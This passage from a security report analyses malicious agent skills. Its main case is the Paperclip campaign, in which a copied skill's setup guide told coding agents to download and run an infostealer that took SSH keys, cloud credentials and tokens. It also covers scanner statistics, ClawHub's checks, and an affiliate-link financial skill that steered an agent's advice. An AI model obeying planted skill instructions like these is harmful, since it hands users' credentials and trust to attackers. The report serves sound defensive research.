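| Forbid remote instructions | No effect, because the theft is in the package's code | Stops the attack if software enforces the rule | No effect, because the hostile code can be in the plugin itself |

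Pinning also blocks fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and update the pin. Each update gives a dishonest publisher another chance to get a malicious change past the reviewer.

The reviewer could also miss a change as small as the one in postmark-mcp. Blind copies are a normal feature of email, so the added line looks wrong only to someone who asks why every message should go to that address. Koi says its automated system flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. Comparing two versions makes an added recipient easier to notice than reading the whole program does, but the review has to finish before agents receive the update.

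A ban on remote instructions can't rely on the model to enforce it, because the model doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. A marketplace could instead require authors to put all instructions inside the package, where the reviewer would see them and pinning the package would keep them from changing. Authors would have to release a new version whenever the instructions changed, which would be inconvenient for a skill that depends on a fast-changing online service.

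This rule wouldn't cover a script that downloads code when it runs, as the Polymarket skills did, unless the marketplace also banned such downloads. It also wouldn't stop a skill from changing its own files after installation, as the poisoned skills in *SkillHarm* did. To catch those changes, the agent's software would have to compare the files with the approved version every time it loaded the skill.

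## The Paperclip campaign: from a setup guide to SSH keys and cloud credentials

In July 2026, an attacker copied legitimate skills from Paperclip, an open-source program for coordinating AI agents, and listed the copies on skills.sh. The attacker later added instructions that led agents to run an infostealer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives the fullest account of the campaign. The attacker also imitated Browser Use, which lets agents operate a web browser.

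Most ClawHavoc skills contained instructions for a person to install malware. The attacker addressed the hostile text in the Paperclip skills to the agent, so a user could lose credentials without copying a command or typing a password.

### From the copied repository to the takedown

On July 2, the attacker used a GitHub account named karli-paperclip to create an organisation (a shared account for code) called getpaperclipai. The real one is called paperclipai. The attacker then copied the entire Paperclip repository into the new organisation, including its skills. The rest of the campaign took a month:

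| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still harmless |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code to the copied program, but not to the skills |
| July 11 | The attacker adds hostile setup instructions to the skills, which rank eighth on the site's list of trending skills that day |
| July 13 | The attacker publishes a Python package called browser-use-headless |
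| July 20 | The attacker publishes a second Python package, paperclip-ai |
| July 30 | The attacker changes the copied program so that installing it also starts the theft |
| August 2 | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs |

The attacker exploited the gap between checking a skill and using it. A reviewer who approved the skills on July 5 would have read the real project's text. The skills were harmless for only six days after they appeared on skills.sh, and the repository around them for only one day, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* attributes the campaign's success to patience.

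### Hours for the packages, weeks for the skills

Defenders found the Python packages much faster than the skills. The attacker published both packages on PyPI, the main public site for Python code. Researchers reported browser-use-headless in under two hours and paperclip-ai within one hour, but the skills carried hostile instructions for 22 days.

The packages were easier to catch because they contained the infostealer. OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), the public record for browser-use-headless, describes a copy of a genuine browser helper with theft code added. The attacker put about 90 blank lines before the added code and gave its functions one-letter names, presumably so a person scrolling through the file would miss it. Blank lines don't hide code from an automated scanner, and a browser helper doesn't need to read cloud credentials and send them to an unrelated address.

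For paperclip-ai, the attacker published harmless source code on GitHub but built the package from different files, which contained the infostealer. A user who checked the GitHub source before installing would have found nothing wrong.

The skills contained only the instructions for fetching the infostealer from the attacker's server, but those were enough for a reviewer to notice. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes an automatic review in which Claude reads every text file in a skill's folder, and reads them again when the folder changes. Vercel says this review should flag, among other things, encoded text that the agent decodes and runs, which the setup instructions contained.

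Vercel also says it hides suspicious skills from its rankings. The Paperclip copies were trending in July, so the review apparently missed them or wasn't working as described. Zenity Labs doesn't explain the failure. The review is supposed to allow much that would look alarming in other software, since skills are instructions by design, so a download in an installation guide may have seemed normal.

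Although the packages were found quickly, PyPI recorded downloads of both until July 26. Some of these downloads may have come from researchers or automated copying.

OSV's *MAL-2026-6947* (2026) describes other fake Paperclip packages that a different account published on npm in the same month. The record doesn't link them to karli-paperclip.

### How the setup guide reached the agent

The main skill files still described Paperclip's real tasks. The attacker put the harmful step in a secondary file, `setup-installation.md`, which an agent was supposed to open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Because of progressive disclosure, the hostile text was not in the context window when the model chose the skill or began the task.

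The attacker placed identical copies of the guide in seven folders and used references between skills to lead agents to it. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to add a task to a Paperclip board:

1. The agent reads the board skill, which refers it to the main Paperclip skill.
2. The agent reads the main skill and finds that Paperclip isn't available on the computer.
3. The main skill refers it to the setup guide for this situation.
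4. The agent opens the guide and follows the installation steps, including the one that downloads the infostealer.

A user who read only the board skill would have found no harmful command in it. When the agent reached the guide, installing software was the obvious next step, so a request for permission to run an installation command would have looked reasonable.

The guide described the attacker's copy as the "only supported" way to install Paperclip and warned against the real project's npm package. This could steer the model away from the genuine installation method, even if its training data included that method. The claim was effective partly because projects do sometimes stop supporting an installation method, and the context window contained no independent source to check the claim against.

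Zenity Labs gives another example of borrowed authority, a file in the copied skill that described skills.sh as the managed registry and the "source of truth" for versions and updates. Vercel itself calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry", and skills.sh's *Documentation* warns that the site cannot guarantee the security of every listed skill. The attacker may not have written the file's description, because the repository began as a full copy of the real one.

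Altered installation instructions also deceive people. Help Net Security's *AI developers targeted via trojanized GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a separate campaign in which attackers copied popular AI repositories and changed the download links in the instructions. The security company Netskope found that victims trusted the pages because they looked authentic and listed the original contributor.

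### Four ways to start the theft

The setup guide was one of four triggers that Zenity Labs recovered. The other three were in code:

- **Skill instructions.** The agent followed the setup guide, which had it download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The download address looked like a routine check of whether a server was working. The Browser Use skill instead had the agent install browser-use-headless.
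- **Python packages.** The infostealer ran when somebody imported the relevant part of the package into a program or used its command-line tool.
- **Installation of the copied Paperclip.** From July 30, a script fetched the infostealer during installation. OpenSourceMalware explains that npm runs such scripts automatically, with the same permissions as the person or build service installing the package.
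- **Use of the copied Paperclip.** From July 6, the server fetched the infostealer when somebody listed, opened or created a company, which is Paperclip's name for a group of agents. The theft started even if that request failed.

Only the first trigger required a model to follow hostile text. The setup guide also directed the agent to install the copied Paperclip, so an agent that skipped the direct download could still have started the theft by installing or using the program.

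The server code ran the infostealer once in each working folder, as a separate background process. It deleted the downloaded file after a minute and suppressed any errors. Paperclip continued to work, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

In its own tests, Zenity Labs observed the theft happening through the skill instructions. It doesn't report which models it used or how often they refused, so these tests don't give an attack success rate.

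### What the program looked for

The program that Zenity Labs captured was a small script of about 10,000 bytes. It didn't search the whole disk. The attacker had given it a list of places where developers' tools normally keep their settings and credentials, some in the user's home folder and some in the project folder where the agent was working:

Unix and macOS: 71 home locations + 56 project locations = 127

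Windows: 52 home locations + 56 project locations = 108

These numbers are counts of the places the program checked, and most developers would have only some of the files. The program recorded which files it had read and which were missing or unreadable. The list Zenity Labs published also contains only targets, not what the program found on any victim's computer.

Many of the targets were specific, such as the standard file for Amazon's cloud credentials. Others were guesses, such as any project file called `config.json` or `secrets.yaml`. For SSH keys, the program tried four standard names, so it would have missed a key saved under a different name. It also took the SSH settings file, from which the attacker could have learned that the other key existed.

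The program ran with the user's permissions, so it could read any file on the list that the user could read. It mostly targeted credentials that developers keep in ordinary files, so unlike Atomic macOS Stealer in ClawHavoc, it didn't need a fake password box.

After reading the files, the program combined their contents with the user's name and email address from Git, the type of operating system, and the paths of the home and project folders. For files larger than 5 MiB, the program recorded only the size. It encoded the bundle as plain text, without encrypting it, and sent it to the attacker's server in a single web request disguised as user feedback.

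The browser-use-headless package also copied all the environment variables of the process it ran in, so supplying a password through the environment instead of a settings file would not have protected it from the package.

### What each secret opens

A stolen credential gives the attacker whatever access its owner had given it. Several of the files on the list hold tokens, strings that a program sends instead of a username and password. Online services usually accept a valid token without a second login step, so two-factor authentication on the account may not help.

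| Secret | Example of a location checked | What the attacker can do with it | What can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH private key | `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Log in to servers, or change code, wherever the owner has registered the matching public key | A strong passphrase, or a hardware key |
| Cloud access key | `~/.aws/credentials` | Read stored data, start servers or change settings, depending on the key's permissions | Narrow permissions and quick revocation |
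| Cached cloud login | `~/.azure/msal_token_cache.json` | Act as the user in the cloud account without logging in | A short lifetime, if the cache can't be used to renew the login |
| Git token | `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` | Read private code and, with write access, change it | Read-only access to a few repositories, and an expiry date |
| Package-publishing token | `~/.pypirc` or `~/.npmrc` | Release malicious versions under the owner's name | A token that works for only one package and expires quickly |
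| Project `.env` file | `./.env` in the project folder | Use the project's database passwords and keys for payment, email or AI services | Test credentials that don't work on live systems |

The owner of an SSH key keeps the private part and gives the public part to a server, which uses it to verify the owner's identity. A private key doesn't show which servers accept it, but the program also copied the user's SSH settings and the list of servers the computer had contacted. The attacker could therefore have learned where to try the key.

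A publishing token puts other people at risk as well as its owner, because an attacker can use it to send malware to everyone who installs the package. SafeDep's *Malicious litellm 1.82.8* describes an attack on LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to language models. A compromised security scanner ran in LiteLLM's build system and stole the project's PyPI password. The attacker then used the password to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, although SafeDep describes the link between the two compromises only as likely.

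Malware can also repeat this process automatically. Unit 42 describes ChainDrop, which steals npm publishing tokens and uses them to infect and republish more packages. It infected more than 400 packages.

ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR found 20 real developer repositories where an attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add malware. That campaign also used look-alike skills, but ThreatRoundup doesn't connect it to the Paperclip attacker.

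### From one laptop to a company's code

Suppose Maya works for a company that makes booking software for medical clinics. She wants to try Paperclip, finds the copied skills on skills.sh, and asks her coding agent to set up a task board. The agent opens the setup guide and asks to run an installation command. Maya approves it because she asked for an installation.

The program reads her SSH key, a GitHub token and the booking project's `.env` file, then sends them to the attacker. The token lets the attacker list the company's private repositories and download the booking software. It also has write access, so the attacker adds a few lines that copy the passwords of clinic staff when they log in. If the company releases new code automatically, the next update delivers those lines to the clinics.

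If Maya's token had allowed her only to read the company's public documentation, the attacker couldn't have used it to download or change the booking software. A token that expired after an hour would have offered only limited protection, because the OSV record indicates that the attacker tested stolen credentials quickly. Malware that stays on a machine can also take new tokens as they appear, and ChainDrop extracts temporary credentials from the memory of GitHub's build machines.

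The attacker could then try the SSH key, since GitHub also accepts SSH keys for reading and changing code. If Maya had protected the key with a strong passphrase, the stolen file would be encrypted and practically useless. The attacker might crack a short passphrase, because they could test guesses on their own computers without limit.

Maya's SSH login would be safer with a hardware key, a small device that holds the private key and usually requires the user to touch it before each login. The program could copy the related file from Maya's laptop, but the attacker couldn't log in without the device.

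However, a hardware key for SSH wouldn't protect the GitHub token, and a passphrase wouldn't protect the passwords in the `.env` file. The attacker needs only one credential that works. If the `.env` file contains the password for the live database, and the database accepts connections from the internet, the attacker could take the clinics' data without touching the code.

The company could also require a second developer to approve every change before release. This might stop the attacker's lines from reaching the clinics, but it wouldn't prevent the attacker from reading the private code.

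### Why 1.7 million installs isn't 1.7 million victims

By August 2, the install counters of the copied Paperclip skills added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that this total isn't a count of users and that it doesn't know how many people the campaign affected. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* repeats the warning, but its headline refers to victims.

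The total counts each skill separately. On July 11, six skills had about 46,600 installs between them, and the leading one had about 7,800. By August, individual skills had close to 300,000 each:

July 11: 46,600 / 6 ≈ 7,800 installs per skill

August 2: 1,700,000 / 6 ≈ 283,000 installs per skill

The average on July 11 was almost the same as the count for the leading skill, so the six counts must have been nearly equal. The simplest explanation is that most users installed all six together, which the installer allows. The family may therefore have had around 283,000 installations, some of them by the same people.

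skills.sh can't easily tell when one person installs a skill repeatedly. skills.sh's *Privacy* explains that the site uses a short fingerprint to remove duplicates within an hour and then discards it. A user who installs a skill on Monday and again on Tuesday would add two to the count. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub counts only the first successful installation of a plugin by each user, which comes closer to a number of people.

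The attacker may also have inflated the install counts. One of the copied skills already had 2,264 installs on July 5, when the repository was three days old. Vercel considers a sudden rise by a new skill from an unknown source a warning sign, and it reports that people tried to inflate counts within days of the site's launch. But genuine users could have caused the rise if they mistook the copy for the real Paperclip, and Zenity Labs doesn't accuse the attacker of faking installs.

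The count also misses some installs. According to its documentation on Mintlify, the installer doesn't report installs on automated build machines by default, and users can turn reporting off on other machines. Build machines often hold cloud keys and publishing tokens, so the count may leave out some of the most valuable targets.

Even an accurate user count wouldn't show how many people lost credentials. Some users installed the skills before July 11 and may never have updated them. Others already had the real Paperclip running, so their agents had no reason to open the setup guide. An agent could also have refused the download or run in a sandbox without credentials.

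### Evidence of actual theft

The strongest evidence that the infostealer worked comes from tests by Zenity Labs, in which a live agent ran each skill in a sandbox with fake credentials and sensitive files as bait (Zenity, 2026). In the Paperclip tests, the attacker's server delivered the infostealer, which then collected credentials. This confirms that the attack could succeed against a real agent, but the credentials were bait.

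Zenity Labs says it observed the original server from July 16 to July 21. The hostile skills were available for 22 days, so the tests don't establish that the server delivered the infostealer that whole time.

The OSV record for browser-use-headless adds that the attacker "quickly validated" stolen credentials, meaning the attacker checked whether they worked. Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026), a copy of the record for the second package, says the same. Neither record says whose credentials they were. They may also have been bait, since researchers can most easily notice a login attempt when it uses a credential they planted.

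Even if no real user's credentials were involved, these records suggest that somebody was actively testing what the packages sent. The skills used the same server as the packages, so the attacker probably wanted credentials from the skills too. None of these sources names a person or company that lost credentials or describes a break-in that began with the Paperclip skills.

Zenity had a commercial reason to publicise the campaign because it sells security for AI agents and launched a free skill-testing service the same week. However, the OSV records independently confirm the malicious packages and the server address, and an Internet Archive copy from July 11 shows the skills in the trending list.

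The takedown did not remove copies that users had already installed. Zenity Labs advises them to treat a computer as compromised if the infostealer ran, and to replace all accessible credentials if they can't rule that out. Some versions left a marker file called `.paperclip_ai` in the home folder, but the program from the setup guide was supposed to be deleted after it ran. A user who followed that guide can't assume their keys are safe just because the marker is missing.

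## Counting malicious and vulnerable skills

Published figures for the share of skills that are dangerous range from 0.16% to more than 40%, largely because researchers have counted different things.

### Four problems that often share one total

A **malicious** skill is one whose author intended harm. Researchers can't observe intent, so they usually infer it from a mismatch between a skill's stated purpose and what it does. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers 131 confirmed malicious skills, 82 of which hid a harmful payload behind an innocent purpose.

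A **vulnerable** skill has a weakness that someone other than its author could exploit. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories. Although nothing in the skills' text was wrong, an attacker could have registered the old account names and replaced the skills. The researchers kept the names reserved to prevent this.

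An **exposed** skill brings outside text into the context window, and that text may carry an indirect injection. Some skills, such as one that summarises the news, can't work without outside text.

A skill with **careless handling of secrets** makes the agent handle passwords or keys in ways that could leak them, such as printing a key in a reply.

One skill can have several of these problems. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, offered a skill that made agents fetch new instructions from the site every few hours and handle their Moltbook keys in plain text. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* that Moltbook's operator could have hijacked every agent that used the skill, though they don't accuse the operator of doing so.

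Intent can also be hard to judge. A skill called "buy-anything" collects credit card details and makes purchases. *ClawdPwned*, an ICLR 2026 paper, lists it as likely malicious, but SC Media's *Reports shed light on more OpenClaw vulnerabilities* names it as the worst case in a study of insecure design by the security company Snyk. A shopping assistant needs a way to pay, so a malicious developer and a careless one could write much the same skill.

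### 26.1% and 0.16% from the same two registries

The most widely cited figure comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025, they collected 42,447 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They then dropped duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose repositories had disappeared. That left 31,132. Li and colleagues describe the study as having scanned all 42,447, but the percentage refers to the smaller set:

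8,126 flagged / 31,132 analysed = 26.1%

To find the 8,126, the researchers first searched for risky code and phrases using fixed rules and a set of language-model scanners. This produced 12,847 candidates, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged one by one. The researchers called every remaining problem a "vulnerability", whether it suggested malice, poor programming or just a risky habit.

About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity problems, such as not fixing the version of a software library. Another 5.2% of the total had patterns that the researchers considered strong signs of malice. Even these may not all be malicious, since when the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills themselves, they found clear signs of malice in only 23. Their method also flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, many of which have to read credentials to work.

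A month later, an overlapping team looked only for malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. A search for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake keys as bait. In these tests, 762 skills did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
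3. Two researchers reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original set.

Most of the 605 skills the team rejected in the last step were legitimate tools, such as password managers. The registries removed all 157 confirmed skills after the team reported them.

The 0.16% is a minimum because each test lasted at most 60 seconds. To estimate what they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They judged 1.9% of these to be missed attacks. At that rate, the 4,130 candidates would include about 78 more malicious skills, raising the share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the reviewed candidates contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If all of these triggers were harmful, which seems unlikely, the share would be about 4%.

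### ClawHub in February 2026

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk scanned 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by February 3, when ClawHavoc was at its height. Their scanner found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), and they confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious.

They didn't have time to review everything the scanner flagged, so 76 is also a minimum. Koi audited the same registry at about the same time and found 341 malicious skills, so many of the unreviewed skills probably belonged to ClawHavoc.

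The same scan is the source of three other figures that later articles often quote without their definitions:

- **17.7% fetch outside content.** This measures exposure, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say many of these skills are harmless by design.
- **7.1% handle credentials carelessly.** Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) gives the number as 283 and distinguishes the problem from malware. SC Media nevertheless calls the skills "illicit".
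- **91% use prompt injection.** This is a share of the 76 confirmed malicious skills. Across all of ClawHub, the scanner found prompt injection in 2.6%.

Only 0.7% of skills contained somebody's password or key, which is a separate measure from the 7.1%. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 238,180 skills and tested the credentials they found, of which only 12 worked. A skill that contains no key can still leak a user's key by telling the agent to paste it into a command.

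The 91% looks hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' finding that only 12 of 703 malicious skills tried to take control of the agent. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Snyk's scanner counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose, which could include a fake prerequisite. Snyk also drew its 76 cases from skills the scanner had already flagged, which excluded attacks it couldn't recognise.

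*ClawdPwned* compared 2,556 ClawHub skills with a standard list of ten risks for language-model software and found that 49 (1.9%) were likely malicious. The match with Snyk's figure is partly luck, since the 49 include a tool for manipulating votes on Reddit, which would harm other people more than the user. The paper also gives percentages for attack methods, such as 92.4% for disclosure of sensitive information, that can't be shares of 49 skills and must describe a larger group.

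### Later and larger counts

*MalSkills* (2026) tested a detection method on skills from seven registries. The method flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. If the collection, Wild-Skills-150K, holds about 150,000 skills as its name suggests, roughly 0.27% of them were confirmed malicious.

ClawHub's own automated review gives a similar result. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) reports the review's verdicts on 67,453 skills that were public on May 31. The review labelled 206 as malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 as suspicious (37.8%). A suspicious label means that someone should check the skill before trusting it, perhaps because it requests broad access or is poorly explained. Even the malicious group includes a browser tool that was openly advertised as a way around bot detection, which might not harm the person who installs it.

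Live in the Future reports figures from ESET, an antivirus company that scanned nearly 900,000 skills between March and May. ESET blocked more than 3,000 as malicious, again about 0.3%, and classified around 25,000 as suspicious.

Outside ClawHub's bad weeks in February, four counts put the share of malicious skills between 0.16% and about 0.3%. This range is the best available estimate, though all four counts relied at least partly on automated detection and could have missed the same well-hidden attacks.

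OX Security, another security vendor, reports much higher percentages because it calculates them from only the skills it flagged, not all the skills it examined. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026, including skills, MCP servers and ordinary code packages. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description), and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

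Neither figure is a share of all skills. If OX had flagged 1% of skills, the 26% would be 0.26% of the total. The magazine doesn't report how many skills OX flagged, so we can't calculate the actual share. An instruction to send data out can also be legitimate. In ClawHub's data, one scanner warned of data exfiltration in 1,196 skills that the registry judged clean and 996 it judged suspicious.

| Study | Skills and date | Checks by people | Result |
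|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from two registries, December 2025 | 200 skills to test accuracy, plus the 87 riskiest | 26.1% with any risky pattern |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same registries, January 2026 | All 762 that acted suspiciously in tests | 0.16% malicious |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 from ClawHub, February 2026 | Some of the flagged skills | 1.9% malicious; 17.7% exposed; 7.1% careless with secrets |
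| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 from ClawHub, early 2026 | Not stated | 1.9% likely malicious |
| *MalSkills* | Seven registries, published March 2026 | All 620 flagged skills | 400 malicious |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 from three registries and GitHub, March 2026 | 18 repositories | 3.8–41.9% flagged, depending on scanner and registry |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 from ClawHub, May 2026 | No human labels released | 0.3% malicious; 37.8% suspicious |
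| ESET, in Live in the Future | Nearly 900,000, March–May 2026 | Not stated | About 0.3% malicious; 2.8% suspicious |
| OX, in Infosecurity Magazine | Part of 542,207 components, July–October 2026 | Not stated | 26% and 44% of *flagged* skills, as above |

### How false alarms inflate a count

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest:

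malicious skills flagged: 160 × 0.90 = 144

harmless skills flagged: 99,840 × 0.01 ≈ 998

total flagged: 144 + 998 = 1,142

A report based on this scan would put the malicious share at 1.1%, seven times the true figure, and only about one flagged skill in eight would be malicious. More generally, if *p* is the true share of malicious skills, *s* the share of them that the scanner catches and *f* its false-positive rate, then

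share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

When *p* is very small, the first term is nearly zero and the result is close to *f*, so the count mostly measures the scanner's mistakes.

Real scanners can have false-alarm rates above 1%. In an accuracy test by Liu, Wang and colleagues, their method caught 82.5% of vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. At those rates, a search for the 160 malicious skills would flag about 5,900, of which roughly one in 45 would be malicious. These errors matter much less when the method is used as intended, to find vulnerable skills, because those are common. When the researchers corrected for false alarms and missed cases, their estimate of the share of vulnerable skills rose only from 26.1% to 26.5%.

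A scanner that raises no false alarms on a small test may still raise many in a large scan. Snyk's critical-level checks raised none on the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, but a scanner with a 2% false-positive rate would pass that test about 13% of the time. Guo and colleagues later ran Snyk's scanner on 4,000 harmless skills and got 82 false alarms, about 2%. At that rate, a scan of ClawHub's 3,984 skills in February would have produced around 80 false alarms, slightly more than the 76 malicious skills Snyk confirmed.

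Many false alarms are triggered by ordinary behavior. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library for researchers, reports that a scanner repeatedly flagged skills for reading their own access key and sending it to their own service, which is how most online services work. The library's maintainers have an interest in making it look safe, but they record one finding from a related rule as genuine.

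Holzbauer and colleagues tried to filter out such cases by checking whether a flagged skill fitted the GitHub project around it. From a sample of skills that two tools had both flagged, they compared 2,887 with their projects' code and documentation. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and the sample excluded ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place.

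The filter probably also clears some real attacks. The Paperclip attacker copied a whole project, so most of the content around the malicious setup guide was genuine. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and found all of them harmless. But even if one in ten of the flagged repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain none about 15% of the time.

### Duplicates, removals and headlines

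A few attackers can account for most of the malicious skills in a count. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. Snyk counted copies separately if they had a new name or author. This is reasonable for measuring what a user might find, but it exaggerates the number of distinct attacks.

The share flagged also depends on whether skills or repositories are counted. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of the skills.sh skills they examined were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill. A repository with more skills has more chances to contain a flagged one.

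Removals, by contrast, lower the figures. Snyk used a historical copy of ClawHub that included deleted skills, while the May data covers only the latest versions of skills that were still public. The fall from 1.9% to 0.3% could therefore reflect any combination of better moderation, a larger registry and fewer attacks. Liu, Wang and colleagues could not analyze 7,353 skills because their repositories were deleted before the analysis began, and they suspect that malicious skills were overrepresented among them.

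Security companies benefit from reporting large numbers of threats. Snyk headlined its February study "Prompt Injection in 36%" of skills and "1467 Malicious Payloads", but according to the article, 1,467 skills had at least one security flaw of any severity, including careless handling of keys. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills. ESET released its figures with the announcement of a €40 million investment in AI security.

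A registry has the opposite incentive. A low malicious share benefits ClawHub, and two of the researchers behind the May data, including its lead author, work for the OpenClaw Foundation. But they warn against using the verdicts to estimate how common malicious skills are, and they published the data so that others can check it.

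## Screening skills before installation

When ClawHavoc began, ClawHub published skills without checking them. It first responded by letting users report suspicious skills, which helps only after someone notices a problem. It then added automatic checks in February and June 2026.

### ClawHub's checks

From February, ClawHub checked every skill with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs the skill's files into an archive and calculates its hash, a fingerprint of the contents. If VirusTotal has already analysed that archive, it returns the stored result. Otherwise, ClawHub uploads the archive for a new scan.

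Antivirus engines search the files for known malware. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which is based on Google's Gemini model, also reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to, then summarises what the skill does. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scans daily because antivirus engines are updated to recognise new malware. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain language doesn't match any virus signature.

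ClawHub intended its own review, ClawScan, to cover that gap. ClawScan uses a language model to assess whether a skill's instructions, code and requested access fit its stated purpose. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) gives an early result, from February 11, for a skill called "Skill Audit". The model classified the skill as benign but flagged that SKILL.md mentioned a command missing from the skill's program, a mismatch that an antivirus engine isn't designed to detect.

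In June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. According to OpenClaw, it looks for hidden instructions, excessive access and mismatches between a skill's purpose and its behaviour. ClawScan now used SkillSpector's findings, the results from VirusTotal and from static analysis (a search for dangerous code patterns), and the publisher's history to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone could not block a skill.

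OpenClaw expected the three scanners to flag mostly the same skills. Of 67,453 skills, however, all three flagged only 468 (0.69%). For each pair of scanners, OpenClaw divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged:

VirusTotal and SkillSpector: 3,286 / (5,225 + 32,856 − 3,286) = 9.4%

VirusTotal and static analysis: 586 / (5,225 + 4,434 − 586) = 6.5%

The first figure could not have exceeded 15.9%, even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did, because SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills. The second figure is better evidence of disagreement, because the two scanners it compares flagged similar numbers of skills.

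Of the 206 skills that ClawScan labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Koc and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with malware in the skills' bundled code. ClawScan received VirusTotal's result before classifying each skill, so their agreement doesn't show that VirusTotal was right. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills but only 6.8% of those ClawScan labelled malicious, so its warnings were a poor guide to ClawScan's malicious labels.

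ClawHub has changed its set of scanners again. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, ClawScan's own analysis and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, but not VirusTotal. A "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. The page gives a separate risk level, which describes how much power the skill has if the user runs it as intended. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account can therefore do only what it claims to do and still get a medium risk level.

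### Five harmful skills that remained available

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five harmful skills that nobody had blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't show how often the checks fail.

Two of the skills offered help with TradingView, a service for following financial markets. They used ClawHavoc's method, a fake prerequisite, to install an infostealer on Macs. The attacker had replaced the malware and the server used in ClawHavoc, but the wording of the prerequisite still followed the pattern of more than 300 earlier skills. ClawHub gave one of them a "Pass". The account published both skills on May 17, near the end of the study, so they may not have been available for long.

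The third skill, "omnicogg", delivered Atomic macOS Stealer from a server that researchers had already linked to ClawHavoc. It escaped detection because one of its files exceeded the size limit of many scanners. The security company JFrog had publicly identified the skill in March, yet it was still available on ClawHub in mid-May.

A registry can avoid this kind of failure by holding back any skill that contains a file it can't scan. ClawHub, for example, now rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, which Tencent's scanner can't inspect.

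### A financial adviser with affiliate links

The fourth skill, "money-radar", offered advice on financial products to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It compared banks, brokerages, cryptocurrency exchanges and services for sending money abroad.

Whenever a user asked a question, the skill had the agent first download a product list from an outside website. The list contained about 60 products, each with an affiliate link, which pays a commission to whoever referred the customer. The instructions in SKILL.md were to always use those links. The skill's publisher could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list.

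Suppose a user in Singapore asks for the cheapest way to send money to Hong Kong. The agent compares the services on the list and recommends one. If the cheapest service pays no commission, the publisher has no reason to include it, and the user may pay more without knowing a cheaper one exists. The user would probably be more sceptical of an advertisement than of a recommendation from their own assistant.

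Honest comparison sites often use affiliate links, which don't necessarily cost the customer anything. The case against this skill depends on whether the publisher disclosed the commissions to users and whether the commissions distorted the advice. The instruction Unit 42 translated mentions referral tracking, but it was written for the agent, not for users. Unit 42 doesn't report what users were told, whether they received worse recommendations or how much the publisher earned. It does say that the website had appeared in earlier campaigns that tricked people into pasting harmful commands.

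An antivirus engine has little to detect when a skill downloads a product list and the agent writes an answer from it, because an honest adviser might do the same. A reviewer would have to ask who chose the products and who gets paid.

### A scheme that pooled agents' cryptocurrency

The fifth skill, "letssendit", recruited agents into a scheme to launch a meme token, a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on attention. Unit 42 describes it as follows:

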